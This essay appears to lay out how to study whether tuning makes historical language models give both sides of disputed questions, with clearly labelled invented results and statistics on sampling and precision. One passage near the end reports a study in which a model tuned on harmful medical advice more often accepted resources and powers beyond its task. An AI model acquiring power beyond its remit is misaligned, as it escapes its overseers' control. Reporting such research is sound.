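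The measured effect of tuning depends on how researchers treat responses that don't answer the question. In the invented example below, researchers ask each model a question about free childcare 100 times. When the models answer it, both favour the policy four times out of five, and neither ever gives both sides.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 32 | 80 |
| Against | 8 | 20 |
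| Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Off topic | 60 | 0 |
| Mean stance, counting off-topic answers as 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| "Neutral" share, counting off-topic answers as neutral | 60% | 0% |
| Balanced share | 0% | 0% |

The two models hold the same views, but the base model looks more moderate by the mean and far more neutral by the three-way classification. Bhatia and colleagues told GPT-4o to label an answer neutral if it avoided expressing a stance, which could include off-topic answers. Their base models may therefore have looked more neutral than they were, and the study may have underestimated the rise in neutrality after tuning on WildChat.

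Incoherence has the opposite effect on B, because off-topic answers lower the base rate and inflate D. It can therefore make a historical base model look centrist in a study of opinions but one-sided in a study of balance.

Ceron and colleagues also found some support for using a base model as a guide to its corpus. Across the eight policy areas, the OLMo 3 base model's positions had a correlation of 0.92 with those in a sample of its main pretraining data. But the correlation would be perfect even if every leaning were only a third as strong in the base model as in the corpus. The result therefore suggests that a base model can reflect which policies its corpus favours most, but doesn't show that it reproduces the strength of those leanings. Eight policy areas are also a small sample.

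Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining corpus and by 6.3 to 1 in the supervised fine-tuning data, although a smaller share of the fine-tuning data was political. A historical tuning set could also differ from its corpus. A few dozen passages on disputed questions, all partisan or all even-handed, might noticeably affect the tuned model without being typical of the books it learned from.

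## How would a complete study be run, and how should its results be read?

A study of talkie would need answers to the same questions from its base and tuned models and from a TypewriterLM pair, along with passages that people wrote about those questions at the time. Before seeing any scores, the team would fix its models, prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules. It would also choose one main comparison, such as the score gap between talkie's base and tuned models when both are prompted with role tags at a temperature of 1.

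### Choosing the models and questions

The team should record each checkpoint's full name and file version, because the versions are easy to confuse. Luo and colleagues tested typewriter-1913-7B-base-v2 and two tuned models, but the answer that revealed a leak about the Civil Rights Act came from an earlier version. A TypeWriter model labelled 1938 has since appeared. In *TypeWriter 7B GGUF*, a set of converted copies, croqaz admits to not knowing "which model is which". For the second family, the version tuned on History-SelfInstruct is the better main choice, because tuning on History-LIMA made the model assign much lower probability to ordinary prose.

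The main list would have 100 questions that people disputed before the end of 1913, the earlier of the two cutoffs. A question qualifies if the team can find two texts from before 1914 that defend opposite answers with reasons. Half the questions should still divide people today, such as capital punishment, compulsory vaccination and tariffs. The other half should be disputes that have since ended, such as votes for women, the free coinage of silver, and whether a man could marry his dead wife's sister, which British law forbade until 1907. A modern judge is more likely to expect two sides on capital punishment than on silver, so comparing the two halves could reveal the judge's influence.

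Another 20 questions would test whether the tuned model gives two sides to everything. They would cover matters that nobody seriously disputed, such as whether a debtor who has the money should pay what he owes.

The base model also needs a comprehension check. The team could write 100 short speeches, half for a measure and half against, follow each with "The speaker wished the measure to", and compare the probabilities of "pass" and "fail" as the next word. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers, so a model would be unlikely to reach a pass mark of 70 by chance. The check should use the same formats as the main study, because a model may follow a speech in plain prose but not one with role tags. Leaving out a model that can't do the task has a precedent. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used a large Llama model in its base and tuned versions for English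 but not for Czech, because the model produced no viable Czech texts.

A pilot helps to find badly worded questions, but the team should write new questions for the main study, because questions chosen for showing a large effect usually show a smaller one the next time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how fine-tuning on harmful advice changes the behaviour of modern models. A preliminary run suggested that one kind of good behaviour fell by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan chose that behaviour for the main study partly because of this large fall, and therefore wrote new questions to measure it. On the new questions, the fall was 12 points.

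### Prompts, sampling and scoring

Both talkie checkpoints would receive every question in two formats, as an unfinished sentence and under role tags. The tuned model would also receive it in the chat template, which the base model can't use. The same plan would apply to TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues trained the entries for its chat tokens during tuning, so its base model presumably has no useful values for them either.

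Four wordings of each format, with five answers to each, would give 20 answers per question, or 10,000 from each family for the main list.

Default sampling settings are a poor choice because they differ between models. The example code for talkie uses temperatures of 0.7 and 0.8, while N8Programs recommends 0.5 for talkie-box, along with a penalty on repeated words. Such a penalty might push a model from the argument it has begun towards the other side. Sampling every model at a temperature of 1 with no penalty avoids both problems, and the team can repeat part of the study at 0.7.

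Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make the results less noisy. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100 per cent. Greedy decoding removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, which sampling more answers per question can't reduce.

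Both checkpoints should run on the same machine with the same software. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model on different server instances, its scores varied by up to about 3 points.

Before scoring, the team would remove speaker labels and stray tokens, shuffle the answers and hide which model wrote them. Human coders would score a sample and an LLM judge would score everything. The team would correct for the judge's errors separately on each checkpoint. Coders may still recognise a model by its style, so they should also guess which checkpoint wrote each answer. If they are usually right, the scoring was not really blind. Kaplan's main blind check covered 60 replies, of which a person read only 20. Balance is harder to label than most of what Kaplan measured, so a few hundred answers from each checkpoint would be safer.

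For the corpus sample, the team would take four period passages on each question, 400 in all, cut them to about the length of the models' answers, and score them with the same rubric. Levine and colleagues had not released talkie's training text when they announced the model, so the team could draw on the collections behind TypewriterLM, such as Harvard's digitised books and Hansard, and add newspapers, which talkie was also trained on. The sample would still only approximate what talkie read.

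### Testing the measurement itself

Two checks that Kaplan used would show whether the study can detect a change in balance and whether it reports a change when there is none.

The null test compares a model with itself. The team splits each checkpoint's answers into two random halves and subtracts one half's rate from the other's, which should give a result close to zero. Kaplan compared two sets of answers from each of 40 model configurations, and on one set of questions the 95 per cent interval excluded zero twice, as expected by chance.

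A positive control tests whether the study can detect balance that the team has deliberately added. The team could fine-tune copies of the talkie base model on 2,000 period passages each, with 0, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the passages balanced, and keep the questions and the amount of training the same. B should rise with the balanced share. If it barely moves, the scoring or the prompts are not sensitive enough.

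Kaplan built a similar series from 6,000 medical questions, replacing more and more of the correct answers with harmful ones. Kaplan compared each copy with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can change behaviour whatever the content. A study of balance could compare the rest of the series with the copy tuned only on one-sided passages.

A team that can't afford to train copies could test models that other people have tuned. The page for talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base* lists eight such models. Their balance is unknown, so they can't replace a positive control, but they would show how much D varies when different people tune the same base model.

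### An invented set of results

All the rates below are invented. They give the percentage of balanced answers on the main list for talkie.

| Format | Base model | Tuned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sentence | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Role tags | 22 | 45 | 23 |
| Chat template | Cannot be run | 60 | None |

Testing each model in its most familiar format gives a gap of 48 points (60 against 12), but that comparison changes both the format and the checkpoint.

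There is no single correct way to divide the 48 points between tuning and format, because tuning's share depends on the order of the changes. If the base model is switched from unfinished sentences to role tags first, the switch adds 10 points, tuning adds 23 and the chat template adds the last 15. If tuning comes first, it adds 8 points on unfinished sentences, role tags then add 25 and the template again adds 15.

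The matched gap of 8 points shows that the tuned model is somewhat more balanced even on unfinished sentences, but these leave little room for a second side, so the gap understates the full effect of tuning. The gap of 23 points is the best estimate for prompts that resemble a conversation. It combines elicitation, period register and the modern share, so the 23 points should not all be counted as modern.

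The corpus sample helps a little with that problem. Suppose that 35 per cent of the period passages are balanced. The base model under role tags is then 13 points below the period's writing, and the tuned model is 10 points above it. Tuning could have added the first 13 points by eliciting what the model had read, but the other 10 take it past the average of its sources. This suggests that tuning did more than elicit, but doesn't prove it, because role tags might elicit genres that were more balanced than the average passage.

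If TypewriterLM's gap under role tags is 9 points, the difference in differences is 23 − 9 = 14 points. Tuning would then have moved talkie further than TypewriterLM, but we couldn't conclude that Claude's judging caused the extra movement, since the models also differ in size, corpus and cutoff.

The result also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. If TypewriterLM went from 8 to 17 per cent, tuning multiplied its odds of a balanced answer by about 2.4. For talkie the multiplier is 2.9, so the difference between the models looks large in percentage points but is modest in odds.

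### How precise the results would be

Twenty answers to one question are worth less than single answers to 20 questions, because some questions draw balanced answers far more readily than others. The within-question correlation, ρ, measures how much answers to the same question resemble each other. With m answers to each question,

effective sample = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, an invented but plausible value, 100 questions with 20 answers each give 2,000 / 6.7, or about 299 independent answers per model. When both models are balanced about 30 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent margin of error on the unpaired gap is

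1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 299) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points either way. The table compares this with other designs.

| Questions | Answers per question | Answers per model | Effective sample | Margin on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 299 | ±7.4 |
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 315 | ±7.2 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 597 | ±5.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 541 | ±5.5 |

Doubling the number of questions reduces the margin to about 5 points, while doubling the answers per question barely helps. Asking 200 questions ten times each is almost as precise and needs no more answers in total than the original design. Miller explains that extra answers stop helping once the noise within questions is small compared with the variation between them. Here, after 20 answers per question, the noise is only about a ninth as large as that variation.

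The questions should also be independent of one another. Five questions about the suffrage campaign would partly repeat the same evidence. Miller found that, on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, so it is safest to take one question from each controversy.

With 100 questions, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 30 points where the invented results show 23, and from 2 to 14 where they show 8. The difference in differences is less certain because it combines the uncertainty of four rates. At TypewriterLM's invented rates of 8 and 17 per cent, its margin of error would be about 9 points, so the true value could be as low as 5 or as high as 23.

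A study can also miss a gap that exists. Kaplan's rule is that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors, which is a gap of about 10.5 points in the original design. If the team measured a gap of only 2 points, the true gap could still be as large as 8 points by Kaplan's method for bounding undetected effects. A report of "no gap found" should therefore always include such a limit.

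### Pairing and the statistical model

Both models answer the same questions, so the team can subtract the two rates for each question and average the differences. This pairing makes the result more precise if the models tend to be balanced on the same questions. If their rates had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the margin in the original design would fall from 7.4 to about 5.5 points, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to about 3.9.

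Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports larger gains from pairing on a test of 164 programming problems. Pairing typically lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and also averaging the models' scores over many answers lowered it to between 2 and 4. But pairing helps there because problems that are hard for one model are usually hard for another. Huang and Cai found that the accounts on which a base model yielded to users hardly predicted where the tuned model would yield. If the base model's balance on each account is as poor a predictor of the tuned model's, pairing will gain little, so the team should plan its sample size without counting on it.

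A mixed logistic model can analyse every answer at once. It predicts the log-odds that an answer to question i is balanced:

log-odds = a + b·tuned + c·role + d·(tuned × role) + uᵢ + vᵢ·tuned

The variable "tuned" is 1 for the tuned model and 0 for the base model, and "role" is 1 for role tags and 0 for unfinished sentences. The term uᵢ allows some questions to produce more balanced framing than others, and vᵢ allows tuning to affect some questions more than others. The coefficient d is the checkpoint-by-format interaction on the log-odds scale. In the invented results, tuning multiplies the odds of balanced framing by about 1.8 on unfinished sentences and 2.9 under role tags. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 1.6, a rough estimate of e^d.

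The question terms are easy to get wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. Its first analysis allowed for differences between subjects but not between individual questions, which made the standard error of a comparison about 20 per cent too large. In a study with 20 answers per question, leaving out vᵢ would be a worse mistake and would make the standard error too small, because repeated answers to one question would count as independent evidence about tuning in general. If the two checkpoints were balanced on unrelated sets of questions, the omission could shrink the reported margin of error from about 7 points to less than 3.

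Each additional comparison adds a chance of a false finding. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5 per cent level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19 per cent of the simulations. Naming one main comparison avoids this problem for that comparison. For the other comparisons, the team can use a correction such as Holm's, which makes the tests stricter as their number grows.

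### Reading the pattern of results

A single gap usually has several possible causes, but the pattern across formats, questions and families can favour one of them. The table gives suggested interpretations of five patterns.

| Pattern | Favoured explanation | Strongest rival | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in every shared format | Tuning made the model more inclined to give both sides | Tuning made it better at addressing the question | Compare only the answers that address the question |
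| Extra balance only under the chat template | The special tokens trigger a manner learned in tuning | Answers are longer under the template | Count the answers that reach both sides within 100 tokens |
| A gap only on questions contested today | Modern data or a modern judge favoured balance on live disputes | Period writers treated those questions more even-handedly | Match the two halves of the list by their corpus rates |
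| Equal gaps in both families | Both kinds of tuning brought out habits from period text | Claude models influenced both | Tune both base models on the same period text without a modern model |
| A base model that fails the comprehension check | The low base rate reflects confusion, so the gap can't be interpreted | The check is harder than the task itself | Repeat the check with short examples or a period frame |

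The invented results fit the first pattern, although the gap is much larger under role tags. If the gap remained when only answers that address the question were counted, testing a version of talkie tuned only on period text would show how much of the gap depended on modern help.

A gap that appears only on live disputes would be the strongest sign of modern influence, because a writer in 1910 could not have known that people would still argue about capital punishment a century later but not about the coinage of silver. A serious rival explanation is that some disputes may have lasted because both sides had good arguments, which period writers would also have noticed. Comparing live and closed disputes with similar corpus rates addresses this.

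The team needs to define what counts as "equal" gaps before the study starts. With a margin of 9 points, two families could look alike even if tuning had affected one considerably more. The team might decide that any difference under 5 points is too small to matter, then ask enough questions to rule out anything larger. Kaplan used a limit of 5 points as a reference but acknowledges not having fixed it before the measurements.

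The study can continue if the base model fails the comprehension check in only one format. If the model understands speeches in plain prose but not under role tags, the team can still interpret the gap on unfinished sentences, but it should not use the role-tag gap as the main result, even if it had hoped to.

### Does a base model have an answer to compare?

A critic could object that the base model has no answer of its own, because it continues text in the manner of whatever writer the prompt suggests. On this view, its 22 per cent rate under role tags describes speakers in an imagined dialogue, its 12 per cent rate describes people who write sentences beginning "To give women the vote is", and neither reflects a view that tuning could have changed.

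The critic is right that these rates are not views, and a report of the study shouldn't call the base model dogmatic or open-minded. The base model can still serve as a control, because a control only has to give a stable response to a defined prompt. The team can then keep the prompt the same, change the checkpoint and measure how the response changes. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* uses an older base model, davinci-002, in this way and compares it to steel made before atomic testing, which is useful because it is free of radioactive contamination.

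The team can test whether the response is stable across different wordings of the role-tag prompt. Suppose the base model's rates under four wordings are 19, 21, 23 and 25 per cent. The average of 22 is a fair summary, and the gap of 23 points stays roughly the same whichever wording the team uses. Rates of 5, 12, 28 and 43 per cent have the same average, but the control would depend heavily on the wording. The team would then have to report a separate gap for each wording, and the objection would be serious.

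Tuned models don't always have one settled answer either. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then offered it resources and powers beyond what its task needed. The model declined about as often as the reference model when it reasoned before answering, but 30 points less often with reasoning switched off. If a base model's dependence on its prompt disqualified it from a comparison, this tuned model's dependence on reasoning would disqualify it too.

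The objection is a bigger problem for a historian who wants to treat the base rate as a measure of opinion in 1930, because changing the format can nearly double that rate. The 400 passages from the period are better evidence of that opinion.
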